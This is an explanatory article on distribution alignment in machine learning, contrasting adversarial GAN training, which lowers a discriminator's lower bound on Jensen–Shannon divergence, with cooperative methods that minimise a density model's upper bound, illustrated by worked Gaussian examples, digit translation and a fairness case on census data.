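# Aligning distributions with a shared loss or with an adversary, and why GAN-style training is hard to optimise

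## What does it mean to align two distributions?

Distribution alignment is the machine learning problem of finding a transformation after which two or more datasets follow the same probability distribution. *Expressive Score-Based Priors for Distribution Matching with Geometry-Preserving Regularization* (Gong, Lim and Inouye, 2025) calls it distribution matching, or domain-invariant representation learning. Image generation is an example, and so is adapting a classifier to data from a new source. "Alignment" here means matching probability distributions, not giving AI systems human values.

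The usual methods train the transforming network alongside a second model, and are either adversarial or cooperative. In adversarial methods, the second model is trained against the first. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) introduced the best-known example, the generative adversarial network, or GAN. In cooperative methods, both models are trained to lower the same loss.

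### Samples and maps

A probability distribution assigns a likelihood to every possible data point. The distribution of handwritten digits, for example, puts a high density on grids of pixels that look like a 3 and almost none on static. Nobody can write this distribution down, so people work with a finite set of samples from it. Alignment involves two such sets. *Cooperative Distribution Alignment via JSD Upper Bound* (Cho, Gong and Inouye, 2022) gives the examples of agricultural measurements from two farms and sales data from before and after a major event. The literature calls the problem unsupervised because no record in one set is paired with a record in the other.

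A map is a function that takes in one data point and returns another, so applying it to every sample gives a new distribution. Suppose one clinic records its patients' heights in inches and another in centimetres. Multiplying the heights in inches by 2.54 aligns the two distributions, and a statistician could work out that factor by comparing the two sets of heights, even if no patient visited both clinics. This works only if the clinics see similar people. If one is a children's hospital, the factor that best matches the distributions is the wrong unit conversion.

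Each source of data is a domain. Given k domains X₁, …, Xₖ, the aim is to find a map Tᵢ for each one so that T₁(X₁), …, Tₖ(Xₖ) all have the same distribution. A mapped sample would then carry no information about which domain it came from, and one could only guess from how common each domain is. Often one domain is left unchanged and only the others are mapped.

A map can align two distributions without being useful. For example, sending every point to zero aligns any two distributions. Practical methods therefore add another requirement, such as that the map is invertible or that a classifier still works on its output.

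### Three tasks

The first example is image generation, where one domain is random noise, typically a list of numbers from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and the other is a collection of real images. The real images stay fixed. The map, called the generator in a GAN, turns each list of noise into an image, and the goal is for the generated images to have the same distribution as the real ones. This requires variety as well as realism. A generator that produces the same flawless photograph of a cat every time has not aligned the two distributions, because the real collection also contains dogs and lorries.

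The next task is to make a classifier trained on one set of handwritten digits work on another. MNIST is a standard collection of greyscale digits. USPS is a collection that the US Postal Service scanned from envelopes, at a lower resolution and, according to *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026), with visible differences in slant, thickness and shape. The two look much the same to a person, but in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* (2020), a classifier trained only on MNIST got 79.7% of USPS digits right, against 98.0% for one trained with USPS labels. In the usual set-up, which Gong and colleagues also follow, the 70,000 MNIST images have labels and the 9,298 USPS images don't. Alignment would bring both sets into a common representation where the MNIST classifier also works on USPS. But the two sets could match perfectly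 as wholes while the USPS 4s land on the MNIST 9s, and the classifier would then confidently label those 4s as 9s.

The last task uses Adult, a dataset drawn from the March 1994 US Current Population Survey. The standard task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. *Retiring Adult* (2021) counts 48,842 rows with 14 attributes each, and more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness that used them. Women are under-represented in the data, and being a woman correlates strongly with a lower income, so *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) concludes that any standard algorithm built for accuracy alone will be unfair to women. Deleting the gender column does not fix this, since much of the same information can be inferred from profession and other columns. Alignment instead treats the men's records and the women's records as two domains, and trains a map (here, an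 encoder) that turns each record into a list of numbers with the same distribution for both. If the match is exact, no later system that has only those numbers can recover gender from them. The income predictions lose some accuracy, because income and gender correlate in the data.

### How different are two distributions?

All three tasks need a number for how far the match has got. The standard candidates come from information theory.

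The entropy of a distribution P is the average surprise of its samples, H(P) = −E[log P(x)], where x comes from P. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Cross-entropy, H(P, Q) = −E[log Q(x)], measures the average surprise when x still comes from P but the observer believes in some other distribution Q. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the extra surprise that the wrong belief costs:

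KL(P, Q) = H(P, Q) − H(P).

KL(P, Q) is zero only when P and Q are equal. Let P be a fair coin and Q a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Then H(P) is 0.693 nats and H(P, Q) is 1.204, so KL(P, Q), the difference, is 0.511. Swapping the two coins gives 0.368, so KL is not symmetric. It is also infinite if P can produce an outcome that has zero probability under Q.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their mixture. For several distributions P₁, …, Pₖ, with positive weights wⱼ that add up to one and the mixture M = Σ wⱼPⱼ, it is

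JSD(P₁, …, Pₖ) = Σ wⱼ KL(Pⱼ, M) = H(M) − Σ wⱼ H(Pⱼ).

With two distributions and weights of one half, this is the ordinary JSD. For the two coins above, it is 0.102 nats. JSD is zero exactly when all the distributions are equal, so a JSD of zero means they are aligned. For two equally weighted distributions, it cannot exceed log 2, or 0.693 nats. JSD is the average amount of information that one sample gives about which domain it came from. At the maximum of log 2 nats, which is one bit, a sample always identifies which of the two domains it came from.

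JSD would therefore be ideal to minimise if we could compute it. But Cho and colleagues point out that the entropy terms in the formula need the density of each distribution, and we have only samples.

Treating the samples themselves as the distributions gives the maximum JSD whether or not the underlying continuous distributions match. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) proves that the JSD between a Gaussian and a finite set of samples from it is log 2, the largest possible value. A finite sample puts all its probability on finitely many points, and a continuous distribution gives those points probability zero, so the two don't overlap. For the same reason, two separate samples from one Gaussian also have a JSD of log 2.

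Sorting the samples into bins and counting them would work for heights but cannot work for images. A USPS digit has 16 × 16 pixels, and even if each pixel were only black or white, there would be about 10⁷⁷ possible pictures to spread 9,298 samples over.

### Scoring images with FID

The same obstacle makes finished image generators hard to score, and the field's usual answer is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It drops the full distribution and compares a summary. Pass the real images and the generated ones through Inception, an image classifier that somebody else has already trained, and keep the 2,048 internal numbers, or features, that it computes for each image. Then take the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the features in each set, and compute

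FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

A lower score is better. The formula is the exact squared 2-Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians with those means and covariances, so it fully compares the two sets of image features only if those features are Gaussian.

Two distributions can have the same feature mean and covariance and still be different. *What FID Hides* (2026) reports an experiment that adjusted 512 images of noise until their feature mean and covariance matched those of real photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, while a set of 512 genuine photographs scored 58.6 (lower is better).

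Those two scores are high partly because the sets are small, and FID overstates the distance when samples are few. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* that the worst-case bias of the usual estimate scales as d²/n, for d features and n images. With 2,048 features, d² is about 4.2 million, while n is usually 50,000.

FID also no longer ranks the best generators reliably. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, real images kept out of the training set score 1.68. Many recent generators score better than that, at around 1.5 or less, although people can still tell their output from photographs. In *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026), a generator with an FID of 1.24 does worse than one with an FID of 1.48 on every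 other measure in the comparison. Large gaps in FID between older models probably still mean something, but gaps of a few tenths between good models do not mean much.

FID is no use for the census task because it needs a classifier trained at large scale on the right kind of data. Cho and colleagues note that such classifiers exist for images and audio but not for tables.

### What training needs

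A loss is a single number for how badly a model is doing, as a function of the model's parameters. Gradient descent lowers it by repeated small steps. At each step the computer works out the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter, and moves each parameter a little way downhill:

new value = old value − η × slope,

where η is the step size. Take the loss a², start at a = 3 and set η = 0.1. The slope at 3 is 6, so a moves to 2.4, where the slope is 4.8, and then to 1.92, and so on towards zero. A neural network has millions of parameters in place of one, and the computer estimates the loss from a small batch of samples at a time, but the rule is the same. What the rule cannot do without is a loss that one can calculate from samples. JSD is not one, so alignment methods train an auxiliary model to fill the gap. The type of auxiliary model is what separates the two families: a discriminator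 leads to a lower bound on JSD, and a density model to an upper bound.

A discriminator is a classifier that estimates the probability that a sample came from one domain (say, the real images) rather than the other. Its training data needs no manual labelling, because the source of each sample is already known. If the two domains differ in a way the network can detect, it learns to give them different outputs. If the two distributions are identical and sampled equally often, the best possible discriminator returns ½ for every sample. Some methods instead use a critic, which returns an unbounded score rather than a probability. Both kinds of network are used only during training, and the finished generator runs without them.

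A density model, Q, assigns a probability density to every point. Its densities must integrate to one over the whole space, so raising the density in one region means lowering it somewhere else. Training pools the mapped samples from all the domains and adjusts Q to give the pool the highest average log-density it can, which is the same as minimising the cross-entropy between the pool and Q. Cross-entropy is easier to estimate than entropy here because it requires only samples from the pool and a formula for Q, which are both available. Q can be as simple as a single Gaussian with an adjustable mean and variance. It can also be a normalising flow, an invertible network that transforms a simple distribution into a complicated one whose density can be calculated exactly.

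### An example with one parameter

Real generators are too large to work through by hand, so it helps to have an example in which every quantity has a formula. Let the fixed data come from N(0, 1), the Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The map takes noise also drawn from N(0, 1) and adds a number θ, its only parameter, so the mapped data follow N(θ, 1). The correct solution is θ = 0, which makes the two distributions the same.

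This is a special case of an example in *Training GANs with Optimism* (Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017), where the data have an unknown mean v in several dimensions and the generator has to find θ = v. A pure shift also has some practical relevance. *Correcting Sensor-Induced Distribution Drift with Wasserstein Adversarial Learning* (2026) applies the idea to a simulated particle detector with three layers, one of which sits slightly out of place. The map adds a single offset to the positions recorded in that layer, and the method looks for the offset that makes the distribution of hits match that of an undamaged detector.

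In the one-dimensional example, the KL divergence between the two distributions is θ²/2 in either direction. The FID formula gives θ² when applied directly to the raw numbers, without a classifier. JSD has no similarly simple expression, but it can be computed numerically. At θ = 1, 2 and 4, JSD is about 0.11, 0.34 and 0.63 nats, while the KL divergence is 0.5, 2 and 8. The KL divergence keeps growing as the distributions move apart, whereas JSD levels off below its upper bound of 0.693. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (Chen, 2026) also plots this contrast between JSD and distance-based measures for Gaussians of equal variance.

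## Why does one method play a game and the other share a loss?

Both families of methods avoid needing the missing densities by replacing an entropy in the JSD formula with a cross-entropy under a trainable model. Estimating this cross-entropy requires only samples. It is never smaller than the entropy it replaces, because H(P, Q) = H(P) + KL(P, Q) and KL is never negative.

What separates the families is a minus sign. There are two ways to write JSD for two equally common domains:

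JSD = log 2 − (entropy of the domain label, given the sample)

JSD = (entropy of the mixture) − (average entropy of the domains)

If we use a discriminator's cross-entropy in the first formula, we subtract too much and get a lower bound on JSD. If we use a density model's cross-entropy as the mixture entropy in the second formula, the result is too large, so we get an upper bound.

Both methods train the map to make the JSD small by lowering an estimate of it. A discriminator's estimate is a lower bound, and improving the discriminator raises that bound towards the JSD, so the two networks play a game against each other. A density model's estimate is an upper bound, and improving the model lowers that bound towards the JSD, so the map and the density model can minimise a single loss.

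### The GAN objective

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the game as one quantity, V, which the discriminator D raises and the generator G lowers:

min over G, max over D of V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

x is a real sample, z is noise, and D(x) is the probability that D assigns to x being real. The first term is high when D gives real samples probabilities near one, and the second is high when D gives generated samples probabilities near zero. Only the second term involves G. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes this as a zero-sum game, because the generator's cost is the negative of the discriminator's.

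Now hold G fixed and look for the best possible D. Write p(x) for the density of the real data and q(x) for the density of the generated data. The point x contributes

p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x))

to V. If D can be any function at all, we can choose its value at each point separately. Setting the derivative p/D − q/(1 − D) to zero gives the optimal discriminator:

D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

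If the real data are three times as dense at x as the generated data, D*(x) is 0.75. This is also the probability that Bayes' rule gives for x being real when the source of x is chosen by a fair coin flip.

In the shift example, where the data follow N(0, 1) and the mapped data follow N(θ, 1), the optimal discriminator is an S-shaped curve:

D*(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(θx − θ²/2))

The discriminator's curve crosses ½ at the midpoint, x = θ/2. When θ = 2, its value is 0.88 at x = 0 and 0.12 at x = 2. An ordinary logistic regression can represent this curve exactly, so the discriminator doesn't need to be a neural network here.

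To see what the generator faces when D is optimal, put D* back into V. Let M be the equal mixture, with density (p + q)/2. Then D* = p/(2M) and 1 − D* = q/(2M), so each logarithm splits into a KL term and a −log 2:

max over D of V = KL(p, M) + KL(q, M) − 2 log 2 = 2 JSD − log 4

A generator trained against a perfect discriminator would therefore minimise JSD. The maximum of V can fall no lower than −log 4, or −1.386, and it reaches that value only when the generated distribution equals the real one and D* is ½ everywhere. At θ = 2, JSD is 0.337 nats and the maximum of V is −0.713.

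### Any discriminator gives a lower bound

Real discriminators are not perfect. But D* gives the highest possible V, so any other D gives a V of at most 2 JSD − log 4. Rearranging,

JSD ≥ log 2 + V/2 = log 2 − L,

where L = −V/2 is the usual cross-entropy loss of a classifier on an even mix of real and generated samples.

Dorent, Golland and Wells (2025), in *Connecting Jensen–Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences*, reach the same inequality by a route that also shows the size of the error. Suppose somebody flips a fair coin, draws a real sample for heads or a generated one for tails, and shows you only the sample. Before you look, the entropy of the coin is log 2. After you look, some smaller entropy remains on average, and the drop is the information that the sample carries about its source, which is JSD. A discriminator's output is a belief about the coin. Its loss L is the cross-entropy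 of the coin under that belief, so L exceeds the remaining entropy by the average KL divergence between the correct belief and the discriminator's:

JSD = log 2 − L + E[KL(D*(x), D(x))]

The last term compares two coins with biases D*(x) and D(x), averaged over samples from the mixture. It is the gap in the bound, and it is zero only when D matches D*. Dorent and colleagues were estimating mutual information rather than studying GANs, but the identity holds for any two distributions.

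Here is what the bound gives at θ = 2 for some discriminators of different quality:

- **A constant discriminator.** It outputs ½ for every sample, so L = log 2 and the lower bound is 0. This is true of any pair of distributions and tells us nothing.
- **A threshold.** It checks only whether x is above 1, and outputs 0.84 if it is below and 0.16 if it is above. These are the correct probabilities for a test that is right 84% of the time. L is 0.437 and the bound is 0.256.
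- **An overconfident threshold.** It uses the same cut-off, but outputs 0.999 and 0.001. It is still right 84% of the time, but the bound falls to −0.404, which is worse than the constant's.
- **The optimal S-curve.** The bound is 0.337, equal to JSD.

Lecture notes from the University of Washington give the same construction for f-divergences in general, a family that includes both KL and JSD. Any test function put into the formula gives a lower bound on the divergence, and evaluating that bound requires samples from the generator but not its density. The best bound is always a maximum over test functions, so switching to another f-divergence in this template does not remove the game.

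### The training loop

Taken literally, the formula requires the best D for the current G before G takes a single step. Goodfellow and colleagues rejected this because it would cost too much computation, and because a fully trained D would overfit a finite dataset. Their algorithm alternates instead:

1. Draw a batch of real samples and a batch of noise, and run the noise through G.
2. Move D's parameters one small step *up* the gradient of the batch average of log D(x) + log(1 − D(G(z))).
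3. Draw a new batch of noise.
4. Move G's parameters one small step *down* the gradient of the batch average of log(1 − D(G(z))).
5. Go back to the start.

The setting k is the number of discriminator updates per generator update. Goodfellow and colleagues used k = 1 in their experiments because it required the least computation. The justification is that D stays near its optimum as long as G changes slowly enough.

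G receives only a gradient passed back through D, never a real image. This gradient shows how to change each generated image to raise D's output. If D does not detect some difference between the real and generated images, the gradient contains no information about it.

The loss curve is also hard to read. In the shift example, V starts at −1.386 with θ = 2 and a constant discriminator. Training D raises V towards −0.713, and training the map lowers it again. At a perfect solution, V is back at its starting value. So a V of −1.386 can mean either that the distributions match or that the discriminator is useless.

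Most implementations also change step 4, because it gives the worst images the weakest correction. Early in training the generated samples are poor, and D rejects them with near certainty. D's output is a probability, computed by applying a sigmoid function to a raw score s. The slope of log(1 − D) with respect to s is −D, so if D gives a generated image a 1% chance of being real, the slope has size 0.01.

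Goodfellow and colleagues suggested training G to maximise log D(G(z)) instead, known as the non-saturating loss. Its slope with respect to s is 1 − D, which is 0.99 for the same image. Both versions push the score up, but this one pushes about a hundred times harder when the image is bad. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that it leads to the same fixed point, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that it is often used in practice.

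With the non-saturating loss, the theory no longer quite describes the algorithm. The generator's loss is not the discriminator's with the sign flipped, so the game is not zero-sum and G is not descending the lower bound on JSD. The tutorial says that the zero-sum version is mostly of interest because it is easy to analyse. D and G still conflict, though, since D's update pushes the scores of generated samples down and G's update pushes them up.

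### An upper bound from a density model

Cho and colleagues start from the other formula, here for k mapped domains P₁, …, Pₖ with weights wⱼ and mixture M:

JSD = H(M) − Σ wⱼ H(Pⱼ).

For any density model Q, the definition of KL gives H(M) = H(M, Q) − KL(M, Q). Substituting this,

JSD = H(M, Q) − Σ wⱼ H(Pⱼ) − KL(M, Q) ≤ H(M, Q) − Σ wⱼ H(Pⱼ).

That is the whole proof. The gap is exactly KL(M, Q), so the bound is tight when Q equals the mixture.

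JSD itself does not depend on Q. Changing Q can therefore only change the gap, and the Q that gives the lowest bound is the one that fits the pooled samples best. Training the maps also means lowering the bound, so the full problem is

min over T₁, …, Tₖ, min over Q of H(M, Q) − Σ wⱼ H(Pⱼ).

Minimising over Q and then over the maps is the same as minimising over both sets of parameters at once, so the order does not matter. A partly trained Q still gives a valid upper bound for the maps to lower. In a GAN the order matters, because the JSD result holds only if the maximum over D is inside the minimum over G.

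The cross-entropy H(M, Q) is the average of −log Q over the mapped samples. The remaining entropies H(Pⱼ) involve unknown densities, so Cho and colleagues use invertible maps, whose effect on entropy one can estimate from samples.

In the shift example these entropies are not a problem, since shifting a distribution leaves its entropy alone. The calculation is easier after noticing that H(M, Q) is the weighted average of the H(Pⱼ, Q), which makes the bound a weighted average of KL divergences:

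bound = ½ KL(N(0, 1), Q) + ½ KL(N(θ, 1), Q)

Let Q be N(m, 1), a Gaussian whose mean m is its only parameter. Each KL divergence is again half the squared distance between the means, so

bound = m²/4 + (θ − m)²/4.

At θ = 2 and m = 1, the bound is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 nats. The true JSD depends on the entropy of an equal mixture of N(0, 1) and N(2, 1). The entropy of a Gaussian mixture has no closed form (Dahlke and Pacheco, *On Convergence of Polynomial Approximations to the Gaussian Mixture Entropy*), so we compute it by numerical integration and get 1.756 nats. Each Gaussian alone has an entropy of 1.419 nats, so the JSD is 1.756 − 1.419 = 0.337 nats. The cross-entropy H(M, Q) is 1.919 nats, so the bound exceeds the JSD by 1.919 − 1.756 = 0.163 nats.

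No other value of m does better at θ = 2. The bound is loose because the mixture has a variance of 2, while Q has a variance of 1. If Q can adjust its variance as well, the best choice is N(1, 2) and the bound drops to ½ log 2, or 0.347, which is only 0.01 above the true value. The remaining gap exists because the mixture has a flatter top than any single Gaussian.

| Auxiliary model at θ = 2 | Type of bound | Value (nats) |
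|---|---|---|
| D = ½ everywhere | lower | 0 |
| D checks whether x is above 1 | lower | 0.256 |
| D = D* | lower, exact | 0.337 |
| Q = N(1, 2) | upper | 0.347 |
| Q = N(1, 1) | upper | 0.5 |
| Q = N(0, 1) | upper | 1 |

The formula also shows the cooperation. At θ = 2 and m = 0, the bound is 1, and its slope is −1 with respect to m and +1 with respect to θ. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves m up to 0.1 and θ down to 1.9, and the bound falls to 0.8125. Either move alone would also have lowered it.

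*Towards Practical Non-Adversarial Distribution Matching* (Gong, Usman and colleagues, 2024) compares the two bounds for any number of domains. With k domains, the discriminator becomes a classifier with k outputs, and the log 2 in its bound becomes the entropy of the domain label, which is log k if the domains are equally common. The cooperative method still needs only one Q, because all the domains share it.

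### What a weak auxiliary model does

Lowering an upper bound to some value B guarantees that JSD is at most B, but lowering a lower bound to B does not, because JSD may still be far above it. This matters because, in practice, the auxiliary model never reaches its optimum.

Suppose one domain always produces the number 0, and the other produces −1 or +1 with equal probability. The two never overlap, so JSD is at its maximum of 0.693. Now let the discriminator be a logistic regression on x, so its output can only rise with x, fall with x or stay constant. Neither a rising nor a falling output helps separate these domains, so the best it can do is output ½ everywhere. The lower bound on JSD is then 0, as it would be if the domains were already aligned, and the map gets no gradient.

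Zhao points out that a small distance under a restricted set of discriminators can mean either that the distributions are close or that the discriminators are too weak to tell them apart.

The census task shows that this happens on real data. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021) examined two adversarial methods for removing gender from the Adult records in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*. Neither method is a plain GAN, but both rely on a discriminator to find any remaining gender information. The original papers had reported almost complete removal with very little loss of accuracy. Their evidence for the removal was that a new classifier could not predict gender from the encoded records.

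Gupta and colleagues retrained both methods, with an encoder that turned each record into eight numbers and a discriminator with one hidden layer of 50 units. A classifier of the same design as the discriminator could not predict gender from the eight numbers. The same classifier could predict gender easily after they subtracted each number's mean and divided by its standard deviation, a routine step before training a classifier.

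Rescaling is invertible, and as Gong, Usman and colleagues note, invertible transformations leave JSD unchanged, so the encoded records had differed by gender all along. The discriminator was large enough to detect the difference, since its first layer could have included the rescaling in its weights, but training had not found those weights. When Gupta and colleagues built a similar rescaling (batch normalisation) into the discriminator during training, the results hardly changed. With some of the encoded records, the gap between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions was even larger than with a classifier that had no fairness constraint.

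Gupta and colleagues were proposing a rival method, so they had a reason to look for this. But the check is simple, and the conclusion does not depend on their method working well. A discriminator's failure to tell two distributions apart is weak evidence that they match, particularly if the map was trained against the same kind of discriminator.

A weak Q errs in the other direction. It can make two distributions look further apart than they are, but not closer. In the table, the worst Q gives a bound of 1 nat for a JSD of 0.337, which is more than JSD can ever be. Cho and colleagues discuss an earlier method, AlignFlow, which in its non-adversarial form fixes Q as a standard Gaussian. Its bound is loose at the start and tightens as the mapped domains approach that Gaussian.

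A bound that overstates the difference between the distributions is safer than one that misses it, but minimising it can still move the map in the wrong direction. Suppose that in the shift example Q is stuck at N(5, 1). The bound is then 25/4 + (θ − 5)²/4, which is lowest at θ = 5. Training from θ = 2 would lower the bound from 8.5 to 6.25, which is still too high to indicate a match, but it would move the mapped data away from the real data and raise the JSD from 0.337 to more than 0.63. This happens because the real data cannot move. If each domain had its own shift, both could move to 5 and align there.

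The upper bound is also hard to interpret because it includes the entropies of the original data, which are unknown. These entropies do not depend on the maps, so training can ignore them, but the remaining score is no longer on the scale of JSD. In Cho and colleagues' experiments with pairs of equally sized domains, the scores run from −7.09 on one dataset to 21.70 on another, although JSD must lie between 0 and 0.693. They therefore use the score only to compare models on the same data. Even then, a lower score can mean a closer match or just a better-fitting Q. The discriminator's bound, log 2 − L, is on the same scale as JSD, and a value above zero means that the two distributions differ.

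These bounds hold for averages over the true distributions, but a training set is only a sample from them. A discriminator that has memorised the real training images can score far above the true JSD on those images. A flexible Q can place a narrow spike of density on each training point, which drives the measured cross-entropy below the entropy of the mixture. The estimates are therefore reliable as lower and upper bounds only when one measures them on samples that the auxiliary model has not trained on.

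## How is a cooperative loss trained?

The entropies of the mapped domains, H(Pⱼ), are the hard part of the upper bound H(M, Q) − Σ wⱼ H(Pⱼ). Without them, the method would fail, because the easiest way to lower the cross-entropy is to map all the data to one point and concentrate Q there. Cooperative methods differ mainly in how they handle these entropies and in what they use for Q.

### Entropy under an invertible map

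An invertible map changes entropy by an amount that depends on how much the map stretches the data. If the clinic that records heights in inches converts them to centimetres, every gap between two patients becomes 2.54 times wider, so the density at each patient's height falls by the same factor. Entropy is the average surprise, or negative log density, so it rises by log 2.54, or 0.93 nats. We can calculate this without knowing the distribution of heights.

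Cho and colleagues use the general form of this rule:

H(T(X)) = H(X) + E[log |J_T(x)|]

Here |J_T(x)| is the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant, the factor by which T expands a small volume around x. In one dimension it is just the size of the slope. A map may stretch some regions and squeeze others, so the formula averages over samples. Dropping the constant H(X) leaves the alignment upper bound (AUB) loss:

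L = Σ wⱼ E[−log Q(Tⱼ(x)) − log |J_Tⱼ(x)|]

The first term pulls the mapped samples towards regions where Q is high. The second pushes them apart, which prevents them from collapsing onto one point.

Computing the determinant of a general d × d matrix takes on the order of d³ operations, which is too slow to repeat for every sample. Normalising flows are designed so that the determinant is faster to compute. In RealNVP, the flow that Cho and colleagues use in most of their experiments, each layer leaves half of the numbers in a record unchanged and feeds them to two small networks, which output a scale and a shift for each of the remaining numbers. To invert the layer, one recomputes the scales and shifts from the unchanged half and undoes them. The log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the scales. The next layer swaps the roles of the two halves.

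### The two-step loop

Cho and colleagues train the maps and Q in alternation:

1. Go through the data in batches. Send each batch through its domain's map, and move Q's parameters a small step in the direction that raises the average log Q of the mapped samples. The maps stay fixed.
2. Go through the data again with Q fixed. Move each map's parameters a small step in the direction that raises the average of log Q(T(x)) + log |J_T(x)|.
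3. Go back to the start.

In the shift example with Q = N(m, 1), suppose each step fully minimises the bound over its own parameter. Starting from θ = 2, the best Q has m = 1, which gives a bound of 0.5. With m fixed at 1, the best shift is θ = 1, which lowers the bound to 0.25. Then m moves to 0.5, θ moves to 0.5, and so on. Each step halves the bound, and both parameters approach zero without overshooting. Real training takes only partial steps on noisy batches, but the updates to Q and θ still move down the same loss.

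### AlignFlow: Q cannot move

Two older methods turn out to be special cases of this loss, each with one part held still.

*AlignFlow* (Grover et al., 2019) trains one flow for each domain. Each flow maps its domain to a shared space, where the target distribution is a standard Gaussian. Applying A's flow and then the inverse of B's flow translates a record from domain A to domain B, and translating it back recovers the original record exactly. The flows can be trained on likelihood, against discriminators, or on both, and likelihood alone usually did worst in the paper's experiments. Training on likelihood alone minimises the AUB loss with Q fixed at the standard Gaussian.

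When Q is fixed as a Gaussian, each map has to turn its own domain into exactly that shape. Cho and colleagues tested this on two sets of points in the plane, each drawn from a random mixture of Gaussians, using deliberately small flows with two coupling layers and eight hidden units. AlignFlow's flows did not reach the Gaussian, and the translations between the two sets came out wrong. With the same flows and a learnable Q made of three Gaussians, the translations improved, because Q was free to take on a lumpy shape that the flows could reach.

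A fixed Gaussian has another drawback, even when the flows are large enough. It is unchanged by rotation, so rotating all the codes of one domain doesn't change the loss. Such a rotation can put the codes for 3s in one domain where the other domain has its 8s. When Cho and colleagues translated USPS digits to MNIST with AlignFlow trained on likelihood, the output looked like MNIST but was often a different digit. They suspect that the rotations are the cause, but they did not test this separately.

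Usman, Sud and colleagues (2020), in *Log-Likelihood Ratio Minimizing Flows*, raise the related objection that two separately trained flows map their data to the Gaussian in unrelated ways. They used such a pair of flows to align the corner points of two 3D surface meshes. Each region of space received the right number of points, but when they reconnected the moved points using the original mesh's faces, the surface was unrecognisable.

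### LRMF: only one map

Usman, Sud and colleagues' log-likelihood ratio minimising flow (LRMF) maps domain A directly onto domain B and leaves B unchanged. They derive it by asking when a family of density models cannot distinguish two datasets. If one model is fitted to A, another to B, and a third to both together, the third can never fit better than the two separate models. If it fits equally well, the fitted models give no way to tell the datasets apart. The gap in average log-likelihood between the separate models and the shared one therefore measures the distance between the datasets.

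The private model of the mapped data has to be the best possible fit, so in general we would have to refit it by maximisation whenever the map changes. Minimising the distance would then be another game. If the map is a flow, we can avoid the refitting, because the change-of-variables formula gives the likelihood of the mapped data from that of the original data. This is exact only if the model family fits the original and the mapped data equally well.

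The private models need fitting only once, before training starts, and they give the loss a known floor of zero, which the AUB score lacks. Return to the two clinics, and suppose that heights have a mean of 67 and a standard deviation of 4 in inches, and of 170.18 and 10.16 in centimetres. Let the map multiply the inches by a, and let all the density models be Gaussian. The loss is then

log(pooled variance) − log a − log 4 − log 10.16,

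where the pooled variance is that of the mapped inches and the centimetres together. It is 4.20 at a = 1, 1.62 at a = 2, and exactly zero at a = 2.54.

The weakness of LRMF is that B is fixed, as the real data was in the shift example. With Q fixed too, the best map makes A look like Q, which is the same as making it look like B only if Q can fit B.

Cho and colleagues show this with two half-moon shapes and a Q that is a single Gaussian. This Q can fit only a bell shape, so LRMF does not turn one moon into the other. With a map for each domain, both moons can become the same Gaussian cloud, and running B's map backwards turns the cloud into B's moon.

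That test combines a flexible map with a weak Q. But Usman, Sud and colleagues had advised choosing the Q that fits B best on held-out data, and a map with fewer degrees of freedom than Q. They also aligned half-moons using a single Gaussian for Q, but their map could only stretch, rotate and shift. So the test shows that LRMF depends on following this advice and that a second map removes the dependence.

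In its own paper, LRMF also failed to align USPS and MNIST as raw images with Glow, a more powerful flow. The map learned to match stroke thickness, but the shared model settled into two separate bumps of density, one over each dataset. The loss stayed above zero, so the failure was at least visible in the training curve.

### How much do the extra parts help?

Cho and colleagues compared the three methods on four tabular datasets from a public repository. They split each dataset into two domains by whether the last column was above or below its median. The scores below are AUB losses on held-out data, in nats. Lower is better within each row.

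| Dataset | AlignFlow (likelihood only) | LRMF | AUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINIBOONE | 14.08 | 12.79 | 12.11 |
| GAS | −6.52 | −6.17 | −7.09 |
| HEPMASS | 19.37 | 18.49 | 18.26 |
| POWER | −0.77 | −0.93 | −1.19 |

AUB gets the best score each time, but AUB training lowers that same score, so the comparison favours it. Translation between the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 2 allows an independent check using FID. The average FID was 38.7 for AUB, 57.1 for AlignFlow and 182.7 for LRMF. The LRMF translations failed outright, which Cho and colleagues attribute to a Q too weak to model the target digits.

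Sharing Q also saves parameters when there are many domains. On eight domains, AlignFlow scored 20.16 with 1.46 million parameters and 19.85 with 4.54 million. AUB, which uses one learnable Q for all eight, scored 18.82 with 2.03 million.

### VAUB: an encoder and a decoder in place of the flow

Invertible maps cannot reduce the number of dimensions, so a flow cannot turn a record with dozens of columns into eight numbers. A single invertible map also cannot align all the domains, because applying it to each of them leaves the JSD unchanged. Gong, Usman and colleagues remove the need for invertibility with the VAE alignment upper bound (VAUB). A VAE, or variational autoencoder, is a pair of networks, one that compresses data into a code and one that reconstructs the data from the code.

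The encoder takes a record x from domain d and produces a code z by computing a point and adding Gaussian noise of a learned size. The decoder receives z and the domain label d, and outputs a probability distribution over possible originals. Write q(z|x, d) for the encoder's density and p(x|z, d) for the decoder's. The loss is the average of

−log p(x|z, d) + log q(z|x, d) − log Q(z).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second falls when the encoder adds more noise. The third is the cross-entropy under Q, as before. The decoder has to receive the domain label, because otherwise the code would need to carry the domain to reconstruct x well.

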